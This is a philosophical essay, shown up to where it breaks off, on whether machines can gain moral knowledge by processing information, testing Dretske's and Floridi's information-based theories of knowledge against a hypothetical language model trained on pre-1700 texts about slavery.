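# Can machines acquire moral knowledge from information processing?

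## What is being asked, and what argument would answer yes?

Moral epistemology is the study of whether and how people can know that an act is right or wrong. Artificial intelligence raises the new question of whether machines can acquire such knowledge by processing information. AI systems now process more moral argument than anyone could read in a lifetime and produce their own moral judgements, and some writers expect them to reach moral truths that no human has reached.

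In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60 per cent or so chance that an AI could, at least in principle, find the correct answers to important moral questions. *Against Coercion* (2026) says that if moral values are objective, a rational artificial agent could discover them and choose to adopt them, and its values would differ from human values only where humans were wrong. According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), a system that thought better than any human could try out alternative founding principles for ethics and find new kinds of value.

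These arguments all rely on reasoning power. Another argument for the same conclusion starts from what knowledge is. Information-based epistemology is a family of theories that explain knowledge through information that someone receives or holds, rather than through justified belief. The best-known are Fred Dretske's, which defines knowledge as belief caused by information, and Luciano Floridi's, which defines it as information accompanied by an explanation of why it is so. Philosophers dispute whether machines have beliefs or reasons for them, but not that machines receive, store and connect information. If knowledge requires nothing more, a machine could perhaps know things, including moral things.

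### Information, knowledge and moral knowledge

Much depends on what "information" means, and the word has at least two senses that are easily confused. In the engineering sense, called Shannon information, it is a measure, in bits, of how much a message reduces uncertainty, whatever the message means. Shannon (1948) introduced this measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* to work out how much a telegraph or telephone line can carry. If there are N possible messages, all equally likely, choosing one yields log₂ N bits. A switch with two positions stores one bit, and a teletype with 32 symbols sends five bits per symbol, because 2⁵ is 32. If some messages are more likely than others, a message of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising message carries more than an expected one.

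Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and the mathematician Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, concluded that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. This also applies to moral messages. In a library where nearly every author accepts slavery, a sentence condemning it is improbable and so carries more bits than a sentence defending it. The difference in bits reflects how rare such sentences are in that library and has no bearing on whether slavery is wrong.

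The other sense of information is semantic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* starts from a common definition of information as data that follow the rules of some code or language and mean something in it. Floridi's (2010) *Semantic information and the network theory of account* adds that the data must be true, so false information is not information at all. This definition is awkward in ethics because applying it to moral claims requires some moral knowledge or assumptions. A pamphlet against slavery and a pamphlet for it may be equally grammatical and clear, but where they contradict each other, at most one contains information, and a reader can't tell which from the text without first knowing, or at least assuming, something about slavery.

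Knowledge requires more than holding a true sentence. The traditional analysis defines it as justified true belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* likewise takes moral knowledge to involve roughly justified true moral belief. Floridi replaces justification with what he calls an account, a network of correct answers to questions about how and why a piece of information holds.

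Moral knowledge, on any of these theories, is knowledge that something is right, wrong, good, bad or owed. It differs from knowledge of what people think about such things. For example, a newspaper reader can learn the sociological fact that people disagree over capital punishment, even when they agree about whether it deters crime, without learning which side is right. The distinction is easy to miss with AI, because a system trained on a vast amount of text will hold a great deal of true information about moral opinion and can report it in sentences that look just like moral judgements.

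### The 1700 machine

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text and usually gets further training to answer and act. Suppose someone trains one only on texts from before 1700, most of which take slavery for granted. When a user asks this imagined system, the 1700 machine, about slavery, it answers that slavery is always wrong. Has it discovered something about morality?

Slavery had critics before 1700, and the machine would have read some of them. In the fourth century the bishop Gregory of Nyssa preached on a verse of Ecclesiastes whose speaker lists the slaves he has acquired. In the English translation in Early Church Texts' *Gregory of Nyssa*, Gregory asks the buyer what price he put on rationality and how many coins he paid for the image of God. He says that master and slave breathe the same air and fall ill and die alike, and that the claim to ownership rests on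 a contract that moths could eat. *The ‘Whole Humanity’* (2001) describes the passage as the fiercest condemnation of slavery in any surviving ancient text and says it treats the institution as sinful in itself, but adds that nobody at the time raised the question of abolition. Huffmaster's *Slavery as Foil* (2019) more cautiously reads the homily as a theological assertion, not an abolitionist tract.

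By the 1680s critics of slavery were taking practical action. Lingna Nafafé (2022), in the *Introduction* to *Lourenço da Silva Mendonça and the Black Atlantic Abolitionist Movement*, writes that Mendonça, a prince from the kingdom of Kongo, arrived in Rome in 1684 and brought a case before the Vatican against the nations engaged in Atlantic slavery, calling for the freedom of all enslaved people. Four years later, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned against slaveholding by their fellow Quakers. According to the transcript in the National Park Service's *Germantown Friends’ First Protest Against Slavery, 1688*, the monthly meeting found the matter too weighty to meddle with and passed it to the quarterly meeting, which passed it to the yearly meeting, which voted to take no stand.

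So the 1700 machine is not a clean experiment, because it might have copied Gregory. If someone removed Gregory, Mendonça and the Quakers from the archive, a correct answer would suggest that the machine reached it independently, but it would still be a rediscovery. The example also relies on hindsight. Slavery is a convenient case because readers today are already sure it was wrong and can check the machine's answer against that. They could not do this with a moral truth that was new to them. The example still works well enough for testing an argument.

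### Four ways to arrive at one sentence

"Slavery is always wrong" could come out of the machine in four different ways, and only one of them would be a discovery.

The machine could repeat a known moral judgement. For example, it could find Gregory's verdict and restate it, perhaps in better prose, as a good librarian could.

A machine could also apply a known principle to a new case. The Germantown petition provides an example. Quakers already held that stealing is unlawful and that one must not buy stolen goods. The petitioners had heard that many of the Africans on sale in Pennsylvania were stolen. It follows that Quakers must not buy them. The principle stays the same, and the task is to recognize that it covers these facts.

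Extending a principle takes more than applying it. The petitioners observed that Pennsylvania had liberty of conscience, which they called right and reasonable, and concluded that there ought likewise to be liberty of the body. A slaveholder could accept liberty of conscience and reject liberty of the body without contradicting himself, so the conclusion does not follow from facts and logic alone. Reaching it also requires some sense of why liberty of conscience matters and whether the same reason applies to liberty of the body. The difference between extending a principle and applying it is not always clear. When the petitioners said that the Golden Rule makes no difference of descent or colour, they were either reading the rule correctly or widening it, depending on what one thinks "all men" had meant until then.

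Finally, the machine could make a moral discovery, which means coming to know a moral truth that nobody knew before. An extension might count as one if it is correct and goes far enough, and so might a principle with no precursor in the archive. A lucky guess would not count, because the machine must know the truth. "Nobody" also includes people who left no writing, such as most enslaved people, many of whom may have known that slavery was wrong. A machine that reads only texts can therefore establish at best that a conclusion is new to the archive.

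To tell which of the four has happened, one has to know not only the sentence but also what the machine had read and how it got from there to its answer.

### The argument for yes

The short argument below that a machine could make a moral discovery is a reconstruction from Floridi's theory. Floridi does not make this argument himself. His paper uses examples such as a boiling kettle, the capital of Germany and the death of Caesar.

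1. There are moral truths, and it is possible to know them.
2. Information about them is present in what a machine receives, or derivable from it.
3. Processing can bring out of this material something that nobody has yet brought out.
4. The machine can hold a correct account of the result, meaning correct answers to the questions of how and why it is so.
5. Holding information together with its account is enough for knowing it, whether or not the holder understands it.

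Therefore a machine could come to know a moral truth that nobody knew before.

At least one moral truth must satisfy all the premises: it must be unknown, the machine's material must bear on it, processing must be able to extract it, and the machine must be able to hold the account for it. It isn't enough for the wrongness of murder to satisfy premise 1 and a theorem of geometry to satisfy premise 3. Each premise is necessary, as removing them one at a time shows.

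Without moral truths there is nothing to discover, and philosophers have long disputed whether there are any and what makes them true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. Constructivism is the view that moral truths are fixed by what suitably placed reasoners would accept. Expressivism is the view that moral claims express attitudes and do not primarily describe facts. Realism suits premise 1 best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines realism more broadly, without requiring independence. It lists among the things at stake our conviction that the wrongness of slavery is more than a matter of taste or custom, and that we can find out that our own moral disapproval was misguided. Constructivism also leaves room for unknown truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in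 Metaethics* (2011) explains that constructivism aims to make moral truths independent of our actual judgements. What reasoners *would* accept under the right conditions may be something that none of them has accepted yet. A plain expressivist has to reject the premise. On that view, the 1700 machine has produced a sentence that voices an attitude, which might be admirable and might spread, but there was no fact for the machine to find.

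Premise 2 concerns whether the archive contains the relevant evidence. If nothing in it bears on whether slavery is wrong, the machine's answer could be true only by luck. Texts can contain information their authors did not mean to convey. David Hume repeats the Abbé du Bos's observation that Roman writers, by mentioning trees killed by frost and streets full of snow, unintentionally show that Italy used to be colder. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such material derivative data. The moral case is harder because, while snowy streets and a cold climate are both matters of temperature, what people in 1650 owed one another is not obviously the same kind of fact as what they did, suffered and wrote.

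Without premise 3, the machine may still have moral knowledge, but all of it will be second-hand. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that AI might find moral patterns common to many ethical traditions, but it acknowledges that the training data are products of human culture and that it is an open question whether a system can get beyond them.

Premise 4 distinguishes a finding from a bare verdict. If a machine prints "slavery is always wrong" but cannot correctly explain why, it has at most what Floridi calls semantic information. Its users also would not be able to tell the verdict from a malfunction.

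The remaining premise, premise 5, is stronger than Floridi's own view. Under this premise, *knowledge held* (accounted information stored in a book or a system) is enough for *knowledge possessed* (the state of a subject who knows). Floridi allows that a textbook or Wikipedia contains knowledge, because it stores information along with its account. But he adds that a subject who *knows* seems to need understanding, so the artificial agents of the time could hold knowledge without knowing anything. He left the matter open for future machines.

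Without premise 5, the argument still supports the weaker conclusion that a machine could produce and hold a moral truth, together with its account, that no person or book had held before. Nobody would know that truth until someone read and understood the account. The discovery would then be that person's, with the machine as its source. This is still a large claim, and it might be enough for many purposes.

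It does assume that somebody can follow the account. TU Eindhoven's *The Artificial Ethicists* describes a research project at the university that started from an imagined adviser that disagrees with its users even about their most fundamental values, based on arguments that probably no human could fully understand. Such an adviser would hold the knowledge, but no one would possess it unless the machine itself understood. People could accept or reject its word, and the project examined under what conditions, if any, they should accept it.

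## Can a signal carry a moral fact?

The argument that machines can discover moral truths works only if they receive information about those truths, or material from which they could derive them. Whether they do depends on what it takes for one thing to carry information about another. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an unusually exact answer in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981).

### Dretske's definition

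Shannon's theory measures how much information a channel transmits on average. Dretske wanted to know which information a single signal carries. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives a definition with two halves. Let r be the signal, s the thing it concerns, F some property, and k whatever the receiver already knows. The signal carries the information that s is F if

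- the probability that s is F, given r and k, is 1, and
- the probability that s is F, given k alone, is less than 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading rules out an empty tank and the driver did not already know there was petrol. The connection between the reading and the fact must also be lawful rather than coincidental. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of the room it hangs in but not of an equally warm room next door, because it would show the same reading if the other room were freezing.

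A sentence can be true without carrying the information it states. In an example from Dretske's *Epistemology and Information*, eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant job and send their boss a memo saying that Herman was chosen. If their memos are always accurate, this one carries that information. Now suppose they have agreed to protect Barbara, who is in poor health, by writing "Herman" whenever the lot falls on her. The memo then makes it only 50 per cent probable that Herman was chosen, so the boss doesn't know that he was, even if it's true.

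On Dretske's theory, a belief counts as knowledge only if it is caused by the feature of the signal that carries the information. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If that pattern causes a listener to believe the friend has arrived, the listener knows it, but not if any knock would have produced the same belief. Dretske did not require the listener to have reasons or a justification, because he wanted his theory to allow that a frog or a dog can know things too.

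This makes the theory attractive to anyone who thinks machines can know things, but in the later essay Dretske writes that information can exist without conscious beings, whereas knowledge cannot. On that view, a machine without consciousness could hold a great deal of information without knowing anything.

### Why the probability must be 1

Dretske demands certainty mainly because information has to survive being passed on. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. He calls this the xerox principle, and any probability threshold below 1 violates it. Suppose the threshold were 0.9, and a chronicle reached a library through ten copyists who each got the relevant passage right with probability 0.95. Each step would meet the threshold, but the probability that all ten got it right would be only about 0.6.

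Combinations of facts cause a similar problem. This matters in ethics because the wrongness of a beating depends on several facts together, such as how hard it was, what it was for and whether the victim had agreed to a fight. If a report makes each of five such facts 0.95 probable, and they are independent, the probability of all five together is about 0.77. With a threshold of 0.9, the report would carry each fact but not the combination. It is also not obvious where to set any threshold below 1, since someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

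The standard objection is that real signals never reach probability 1. In *Probability and information*, a commentary printed with the précis, Suppes pointed out that particle counters always miss some particles and register others that were not there. Dretske had written that a boiler attendant who reads the pressure gauge knows the pressure. Suppes replied that 150 years of work on measurement error contradict this. He also thought that one should expect information to decay gradually along a chain of copies.

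Dretske answers that people always work out probabilities against a background they treat as fixed, which he calls the channel conditions. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, but if it is in fact sound, that possibility does not count against today's reading. He admits that the choice of what goes into the background is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, objects that many sources of error are too ordinary to put there, such as children who ring a doorbell and run away. Old archives have similar sources of error, including witnesses who exaggerate and clerks who write what their employers want. By Dretske's standard, much of what the 1700 machine reads would carry less information than it appears to.

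### General principles

Many philosophers think that basic moral principles, if true, are necessarily true, meaning that they could not have been false. If "slavery is always wrong" is one of them, its probability is 1 before any signal arrives. Dretske's definition requires that prior probability to be below 1, so no sermon, petition or eyewitness account could carry the information that slavery is always wrong.

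The same goes for mathematics. Dropping the second half of the definition, which stops every source from carrying the moral principle, would instead let them all carry it. Dretske's example is that 3 is the cube root of 27. A fact generates information by ruling out alternatives, and this one has none, so it generates log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Any signal carries at least 0 bits, so any signal is good enough, including the word of Bubba, the village idiot. In the moral case, a slave trader's price list would be as good a source for the wrongness of slavery as Gregory of Nyssa's homily.

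It doesn't follow that nobody can know moral principles. People know that 3 is the cube root of 27, so the problem must be with the theory or with applying it too broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wider difficulty of this kind, that any causal theory of knowledge has to explain how people gain access to abstract objects.

Dretske describes three ways out. In 1981 he chose to restrict the theory to contingent facts, those that could have been otherwise. This is consistent, but the restricted theory does not support the claim that a machine could discover a necessary moral principle.

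Another way is to treat probability as a person's degree of confidence. A listener may well doubt Bubba, so a better source can still add information. But what counts as information then depends on whom the listener trusts. A planter in 1690 who dismissed every critic of slavery would receive no information from any of them, however good their arguments were.

One could also judge a source by everything it might say, on all sorts of topics. Bubba is usually wrong, so by this standard nobody can learn cube roots from him even when he happens to be right. This is the most promising option for machines, because people can check a machine's record. But Dretske also describes a meter that is perfectly reliable below 100 and erratic above it, though its users don't know this. He reports that philosophers disagree about whether someone who reads "84" on it learns the true value, and he doesn't take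 sides. A machine could be like this meter, reliable on moral questions that people have settled and erratic on the rest. People couldn't check its answers to the unsettled questions, which are the only ones where it could make a moral discovery.

The blog post *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* suggests changing the second half of the definition instead, so that the receiver must be unable to derive the fact from information they already have. This would explain how a theorem can be new information to someone. But any signal still meets the first half for a necessary truth, so Bubba's word would carry every theorem his listener had not yet worked out.

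### A report of a beating

Particular moral facts are easier for the theory because most of them are contingent. Suppose a ship's captain did something wrong to a boy on deck during a voyage in 1690. He might instead have only pushed the boy out of the way of a falling spar, which would not have been wrong. A signal can therefore carry information about whether the captain acted wrongly.

The argument uses what Dretske calls nested information. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries that information too. Likewise, a signal that carries the information that a figure is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle.

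Suppose the ship's log records that the captain beat the boy unconscious for amusement, and that the boy had neither provoked the beating nor agreed to it. Call the log entry r, these natural facts N, and the wrongness of the beating W.

1. The mate who kept the log would not have written this unless it had happened, so P(N | r, k) = 1.
2. No beating with these features could fail to be wrong, so P(W | N, r, k) = 1.
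3. P(W | r, k) is at least the product of these two, so it is also 1.
4. A reader who has not seen the log can't rule out that the captain treated the boy well, so P(W | k) is less than 1.

The log meets both halves of the definition, so it carries the information that the captain acted wrongly. By the xerox principle, a faithful copy in the 1700 machine's archive carries it too. The log doesn't need to contain any moral words, and its author may have thought that captains could do as they liked with boys. By the same reasoning, accurate records of slavery carry the information that the acts they describe were wrong, even if everyone who wrote them approved of those acts.

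Step 2 relies on supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other respect. Supervenience guarantees only that *all* the natural facts together settle the moral question, and a log contains just a handful of them. If the log recorded only that the captain hit the boy, we could not tell from it whether the captain had acted in self-defense, so it would not carry the moral fact.

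Dretske's wording may also be too narrow for step 2. Scarantino notes that the 1981 book contains a second definition, which requires the signal to guarantee the fact by a law of nature or logic. "Beatings like this are wrong" is neither kind of law. If it is necessarily true, it holds at least as firmly as a law of nature, so it seems reasonable to let it count, but Dretske did not extend his theory this way.

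### From carrying to believing

If the argument works, it works for a photograph of the beating as well, and nobody thinks that a photograph knows any ethics.

The argument would also work for the opposite conclusion. Suppose captains were morally permitted to beat boys whenever they liked. The same log would then carry the information that the captain did nothing wrong. To tell which conclusion the log carries, a reader has to know whether step 2 is true, and that is moral knowledge.

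Dretske makes a similar distinction between having information and extracting it. Someone who glances around a well-lit room may see all 28 people in it without having time to count them. The visual experience contains the number, but the viewer has not extracted it and so does not come to believe that there are 28 people. Extraction, which Dretske calls digitalization, means keeping one piece of information and discarding the rest. To recognize the letter A, for example, a program has to produce the same result for every A, whatever its size, colour or orientation, instead of passing on everything it receives.

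The information a system extracts from a signal depends on what the system has learned to respond to. Dretske's example is a child learning what water is. Every sample of water contains oxygen, so every signal that carries the information "this is water" also carries the information "this contains oxygen". But the child has not learned to recognize oxygen, because rust and air also contain it and the child doesn't respond to them as it does to water.

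The 1700 machine is in a similar position with the word "wrong". Its texts condemn murder, theft and perjury but mostly accept slavery, and its training rewards it for predicting what their authors would write. It will most likely learn to recognize what people before 1700 condemned. For murder and theft, this makes no difference. Slavery is the test case, as rust is for the child, because it is wrong but most of the texts accept it. If the machine has only learned what people condemned, it will not object to a slave market. If it does object, it must be responding to something else, though that could still be suffering rather than wrongness. Asking it about painful surgery, which causes suffering but is not wrong, could help distinguish the two.

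A defender of Dretske could hope that the information itself determines which of these the machine has learned to recognize. Baker, who defends a theory inspired by Dretske's, thinks natural information is not enough to determine the content of a cognitive process.

The machine could instead infer the verdict from the log and the principle that beating people for fun is wrong. The principle would then be part of k, the background knowledge. Background knowledge often makes such inferences possible. For example, a chess player who learns that a knight is not on one square can infer where it is, if the player already knows that other pieces occupy every other square it could have moved to.

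The log may carry the fact that this particular beating was wrong, but Dretske's theory does not explain how the machine could know the principle it needs to infer this. Dretske says that one can account for background knowledge by applying the definition again, tracing that knowledge to earlier signals. Scarantino adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has worked out the details. This approach cannot work for a necessary moral principle, because no earlier signal carried the principle either.

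Even with the principle, the inference might not produce knowledge. According to the closure principle, someone who knows one thing, and knows that it guarantees another, is thereby in a position to know the other. *Is Knowledge Closed under Known Entailment?* (2014) explains that Dretske rejects closure. So he cannot use it as a general rule to get from the facts in the log to the verdict on the captain.

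### Signals that only change probabilities

Scarantino (2015) drops the requirement of certainty. On his theory, a signal carries information about something if it changes the probability of that thing, relative to some background data. The amount is log₂ of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. If the probability that the captain wronged the boy is 0.2 on the background data and the log raises it to 0.8, the log carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits in favour. Imperfect archives can carry a lot of information in this sense. They can also carry information about things that never happened, since even a false accusation raises the probability that the captain did wrong. Scarantino accepts this consequence, but the philosopher Ruth Millikan objects to it.

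Lowering the standard does not by itself help with general principles. If a principle already has probability 1, no signal can change that probability. *Natural Information Without Truth*, a blog post about an earlier version of the theory, accepts that signals about analytic truths, or about anything the laws of nature make necessary, would still carry no information.

However, Scarantino's choice of probabilities may leave room for moral information. He takes them to measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim, or how confident the evidence makes it rational to be. It can be rational to doubt a necessary truth if logic alone does not establish it. Philosophers often use the composition of water as an example, since a chemist in 1700 had every reason to be unsure of it. If moral principles are also necessary truths that logic alone does not establish, reports of what slavery does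 to people could make it more probable that slavery is always wrong. A theory of information does not settle which evidence supports which moral principles, or how strongly, so someone would still have to work that out.

Scarantino acknowledges that the weaker standard cannot support Dretske's definition of knowledge, because a signal that only raises a probability can cause a false belief. A machine could therefore receive plenty of information about right and wrong, in Scarantino's sense, without knowing anything about either. Something else would have to turn the information into knowledge.

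## How does information become knowledge on Floridi's account?

On Floridi's account, an explanation turns information into knowledge, whereas Dretske requires the right kind of cause. Floridi's account fits ethics better, since people usually defend moral claims by giving reasons and not by pointing to a signal. It also looks promising for machines, which can store reasons as easily as conclusions.

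### Why information has to be true

Floridi counts only truths as information, so if Mary is informed that the kettle is boiling, then it is boiling. He writes this rule as Iₐp → p, where Iₐp means that agent a holds the information that p. The rule doesn't hold for belief, because people can believe false things. Since information already meets the truth condition for knowledge, Floridi only has to work out what else knowledge requires.

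Floridi (2007), in *In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information*, argues for the truth requirement by starting with a broad definition that counts every meaningful statement as information, then removing whatever causes trouble. He first removes tautologies, since nobody learns anything from hearing that a tossed coin will land heads or tails. He then removes contradictions, which have probability zero and so would carry the most information on the usual measure. Philosophers call this the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. Only statements that could be either true or false remain. But if all of them counted, adding any statement to a database would make it more informative, even if every second entry denied the one before it. So Floridi rules out inconsistent collections too.

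In his last step, Floridi imagines that the only surviving manuscript of an ancient work correctly reports when the philosopher Sextus Empiricus died, and that a copyist changes the sentence so that it is false. The copy is still grammatical and consistent, but Floridi thinks information has been lost, just as it would have been if the manuscript had burned. He thinks a definition of information has to require truth to explain this loss.

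Taken literally, this argument is too strict for ethics, because it concludes that only *contingently* true statements are information. If "slavery is always wrong" is necessarily true, it does not count as information, so Floridi has the same difficulty with general principles as Dretske. But the definition in the 2012 paper requires only that the data be true, and Floridi allows a theorem to be what needs explaining, with its proof as the explanation. That version is the better starting point for using his theory to defend machine moral knowledge.

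### Does it have to be true?

Fetzer objected that nobody may ever find out whether a sentence such as "There is life elsewhere in the universe" is true. Scarantino and Piccinini also reject the truth requirement in *Information Without Truth* (2010), but they don't accept this objection. If there is life elsewhere, the sentence is information by Floridi's definition, whether or not anyone knows it. Similarly, a sentence against slavery could have been information in 1650 even if none of its readers could tell.

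Scarantino and Piccinini's own objection is about how scientists use the word "information". Psychologists study how people come to believe false information, and computer scientists say that computers process information whether the data are true or false. On Floridi's definition, both groups misdescribe their subject. Scarantino and Piccinini also reply to the copyist argument. If someone replaced every truth in a chemistry manuscript with its negation, the amount of information might stay the same, but it would be different information and less useful to anyone who wanted to learn chemistry. This explains what went wrong without saying that the false sentences contain no information.

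Floridi (2010), in *The Philosophy of Information*, replies that people can use the word "information" loosely, just as shoppers can look for tomatoes among the vegetables although tomatoes are botanically fruit. Anyone who dislikes his strict sense of the word can call what he means "premium semantic information". The disagreement matters little for a theory of knowledge. Scarantino and Piccinini do not object to a truth requirement where it serves a purpose such as explaining knowledge, and the definition of knowledge is equivalent whether truth is part of "information" or a separate condition.

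Scarantino and Piccinini count the command "buckle up" as information about what to do, though it is neither true nor false. If moral sentences are really commands too, a machine could collect any amount of moral information of this kind, but none of it could become knowledge on Floridi's theory, because there would be no truth to explain.

In *A critical analysis of Floridi’s theory of semantic information* (2010), Adriaans goes further and argues that modern information theory can reconstruct truth, knowledge and meaning, so philosophers don't need a separate concept of semantic information. Floridi, in *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework* (2010), compares this to explaining football with Newtonian physics. Every match obeys the laws of motion, but those laws don't distinguish Wimbledon from the World Cup. The comparison suggests how hard Adriaans's project would be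 in ethics, though it doesn't prove him wrong. A purely formal theory would have to distinguish a pamphlet against slavery from an equally well-written one in favour of it.

Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, reviews this debate, finds no consensus, and adds a problem about scientific models. The ideal gas model is false of every actual gas, yet physicists get good predictions from it. They also cannot separate it into a true part and a false part. Ethics has idealizations too, such as a social contract that nobody signed. A machine that reasoned from such an idealization might reach a true conclusion, but Floridi would apparently have to call its explanation incorrect.

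### The Oracle and the Scribe

Floridi uses a thought experiment to find out what true information lacks. An Oracle with no memory answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a magic coin, which always lands heads when the answer is yes and tails when it is no. A Scribe asks the questions and writes down each one with its answer. His scroll comes to contain the information that Berlin is the capital of Germany, that it is not the capital of France, and that it has not always been the German capital.

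Floridi thinks it is uncontroversial that the Scribe doesn't know these things. It is harder to say why. The Oracle is never wrong, and if Berlin were not in Germany, she would have said so. The Scribe has excellent reasons to trust her, so he doesn't lack justification. A second Scribe would get the same answers, so the first was not just lucky.

According to Floridi, the entries in the scroll are unconnected because each depends only on a coin toss. With an ordinary coin, each answer has a probability of ½ of being right. The probability that two particular answers are both right is then ½ × ½ = ¼, and the Scribe learns nothing about one by finding out that the other is right. A better coin gives more right answers but doesn't connect them, so even with a perfect coin, the Scribe can't use one truth to explain another.

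Some readers will think that he does know the capital of Germany, just like someone who looked it up in an atlas. The philosopher Tommaso Piazza similarly objected that people seem to learn things by seeing them or hearing about them, without an explanation. In *Perception and Testimony as Data Providers*, Floridi (2014) grants that this counts as knowing in everyday speech, but says that, strictly, perception and testimony only provide data. If Alice sees a yellow light flashing on her dishwasher and has no idea why, she has no more knowledge than the dishwasher's manual, which also contains a true sentence about the light. And if receiving true sentences were enough, medieval scribes who copied Greek manuscripts without speaking much Greek would have been very learned.

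Floridi's strict account seems to have an uncomfortable implication in ethics, that the many people who learned as children that slavery is wrong, and have never had to explain why, do not know it. He can soften this implication because he allows for explanations that nobody has put into words. He says that a dog can know that the neighbour's cat is nasty because the dog remembers what happened between them. Similarly, someone who has never argued about slavery could know that it is wrong through a sense of what it would be like to belong to someone else.

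Suppose the Scribe asks about ethics. Floridi's Oracle does not answer questions that have no uncontroversial answer, so she might have refused to discuss slavery in 1700. An Oracle who also answered controversial questions could tell the Scribe that slavery is wrong and that self-defense usually isn't. He would have the right answers but, like the users of a machine that printed verdicts without reasons, could not say why they were right or work out a case she had not covered.

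But the Scribe could also ask about reasons. "Is slavery wrong because it treats a person as property?" has a yes-or-no answer too, and Floridi lists the Oracle among the sources that could supply an explanation. The scroll could then come to include the reasons, one toss at a time. Whether the Scribe would then know that slavery is wrong depends on whether he could see how the reasons fit together. Floridi offers the comparison of a student who memorizes a geometrical proof without grasping it, and so has the information about the proof but doesn't really know it.

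### Ten questions about slavery

Floridi calls the questions an account must answer "how come" questions. One example is "How come the kettle is boiling?" The answers give the purpose (Mary wants tea), the history (she filled the kettle and switched it on) and the mechanism (electricity is heating the element, and the steam has not yet tripped the switch).

A moral claim needs another kind of answer. An account that answers "How come slavery is wrong?" has to explain what makes slavery wrong. The story of the abolition movement is not enough, because it explains how people came to *think* slavery wrong. Floridi leaves his list of explanations open and includes definitions, proofs and analogies, so there seems to be room for moral reasons.

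Floridi models an account as a flow network, the same mathematics used to describe water in pipes and cars on roads. Answers start at a source, pass through relays such as documents, witnesses and databases, and arrive at the target, which is the information that needs explaining. Each link has a capacity, which is the most yes-or-no answers it can carry, and a flow, which is the number it does carry. Every relay passes on exactly what it receives. The network accounts for the target if every answer the target needs arrives and is correct.

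In this hypothetical example, the target is "slavery is always wrong", and it needs ten answers. Three links lead into it, and their capacities are invented.

| Link into the target | Capacity | What the answers cover |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony about enslavement | 4 | What slavery does to people, including those with mild masters |
| An argument about persons and property | 3 | Whether one person can own another, and whether master and slave differ in any way that matters |
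| Replies to supposed exceptions | 2 | Whether debt or capture in war makes slavery permissible |

At most 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 answers can arrive, however many the source could give, so the sentence remains unaccounted for. Suppose the missing answer is about people who freely sell themselves into slavery. The other nine may explain why most slavery is wrong, but "always" also covers these people. One more link, with a capacity of 1, could carry the missing answer, and the sentence would then be accounted for.

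That works only if there is no bottleneck nearer the source. According to the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow from source to target equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would separate them. If all four links draw on an archive that can receive only six answers from the source, no more than six will reach the target. The 1700 machine could easily have this problem, since few of the people who wrote its archive recorded what enslaved people said. Floridi applies the theorem to testimony about the murder of Caesar, where a witness who forms part of a bottleneck is leaving out some of the truth.

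Floridi assumes that each answer is transmitted only once, so a hundred pamphlets that make the same argument contribute no more than one of them would. This assumption helps anyone working with old archives, where writers copied heavily from one another.

### What the network leaves out

The model counts answers but does not determine which questions to ask. Floridi thinks it shouldn't, since a communications engineer doesn't need to care what the messages are about. In practice, he says, people can agree on a minimum set of questions, as teachers do when they decide what students must know. This would have worked badly for slavery in 1700, when a slaveholder might have agreed to questions about whether the captives came from a just war and whether the bill of sale was valid, and answered them all.

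The structure of a network also doesn't show whether its answers are correct. One could draw the same diagram for "slavery is sometimes permissible", with ten answers arriving through four links. This would not be an account by Floridi's definition, because at least one of the answers would have to be wrong, but it takes moral knowledge to tell which.

The model also treats all answers as interchangeable, even though the one missing answer out of ten can matter most. If that answer were that people may sell themselves into slavery, then "slavery is always wrong" would be false, however good the other nine answers were.

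Floridi allows several accounts of the same information, which is realistic, because people who agree that slavery is wrong often disagree about why. But their explanations still have to be correct. Gregory of Nyssa condemned slavery partly because he believed people are made in the image of God. If there is no God, that part of his explanation is false, but it would be odd to conclude that he did not know slavery was wrong. Floridi could reply that Gregory's other reasons might be enough.

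Floridi's account also raises the question of where explanations end. He says that networks fit together like Lego bricks, so an answer in one can be the target of another. "Nobody can own a person" helps to explain why slavery is wrong, but someone can ask why nobody can own a person. Perhaps the explanations support one another in a web, which Floridi says would suit a coherentist, someone who thinks that truth is a matter of how well claims fit together. But slaveholders could also build a web of claims that support one another. If the explanations stop at some basic truth, such as that suffering is bad, nothing accounts for that truth, and by Floridi's definition nobody can know it. He accepts that some information can never become knowledge, such as facts about a prehistoric civilization whose sources are out of reach, but it would be strange to say the same of the truths on which the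 rest of ethics depends.

Most importantly for machines, the relays do no processing. They don't add, store or combine anything. Floridi says the network is an abstract model, not a blueprint for an algorithm. The Germantown petitioners reasoned from liberty of conscience to liberty of the body. Once they had made that argument, a network could carry it to "slavery is always wrong" as part of the account, but the network could not have produced the argument. So the model can describe what supports a moral finding without describing how anyone made it.

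### Who counts as knowing?

Floridi's definition of a knowing subject has four clauses. A subject S knows that p if and only if

1. p is semantic information, and therefore true;
2. q accounts for p;
3. S holds the information that p; and
4. S holds the information that q accounts for p.

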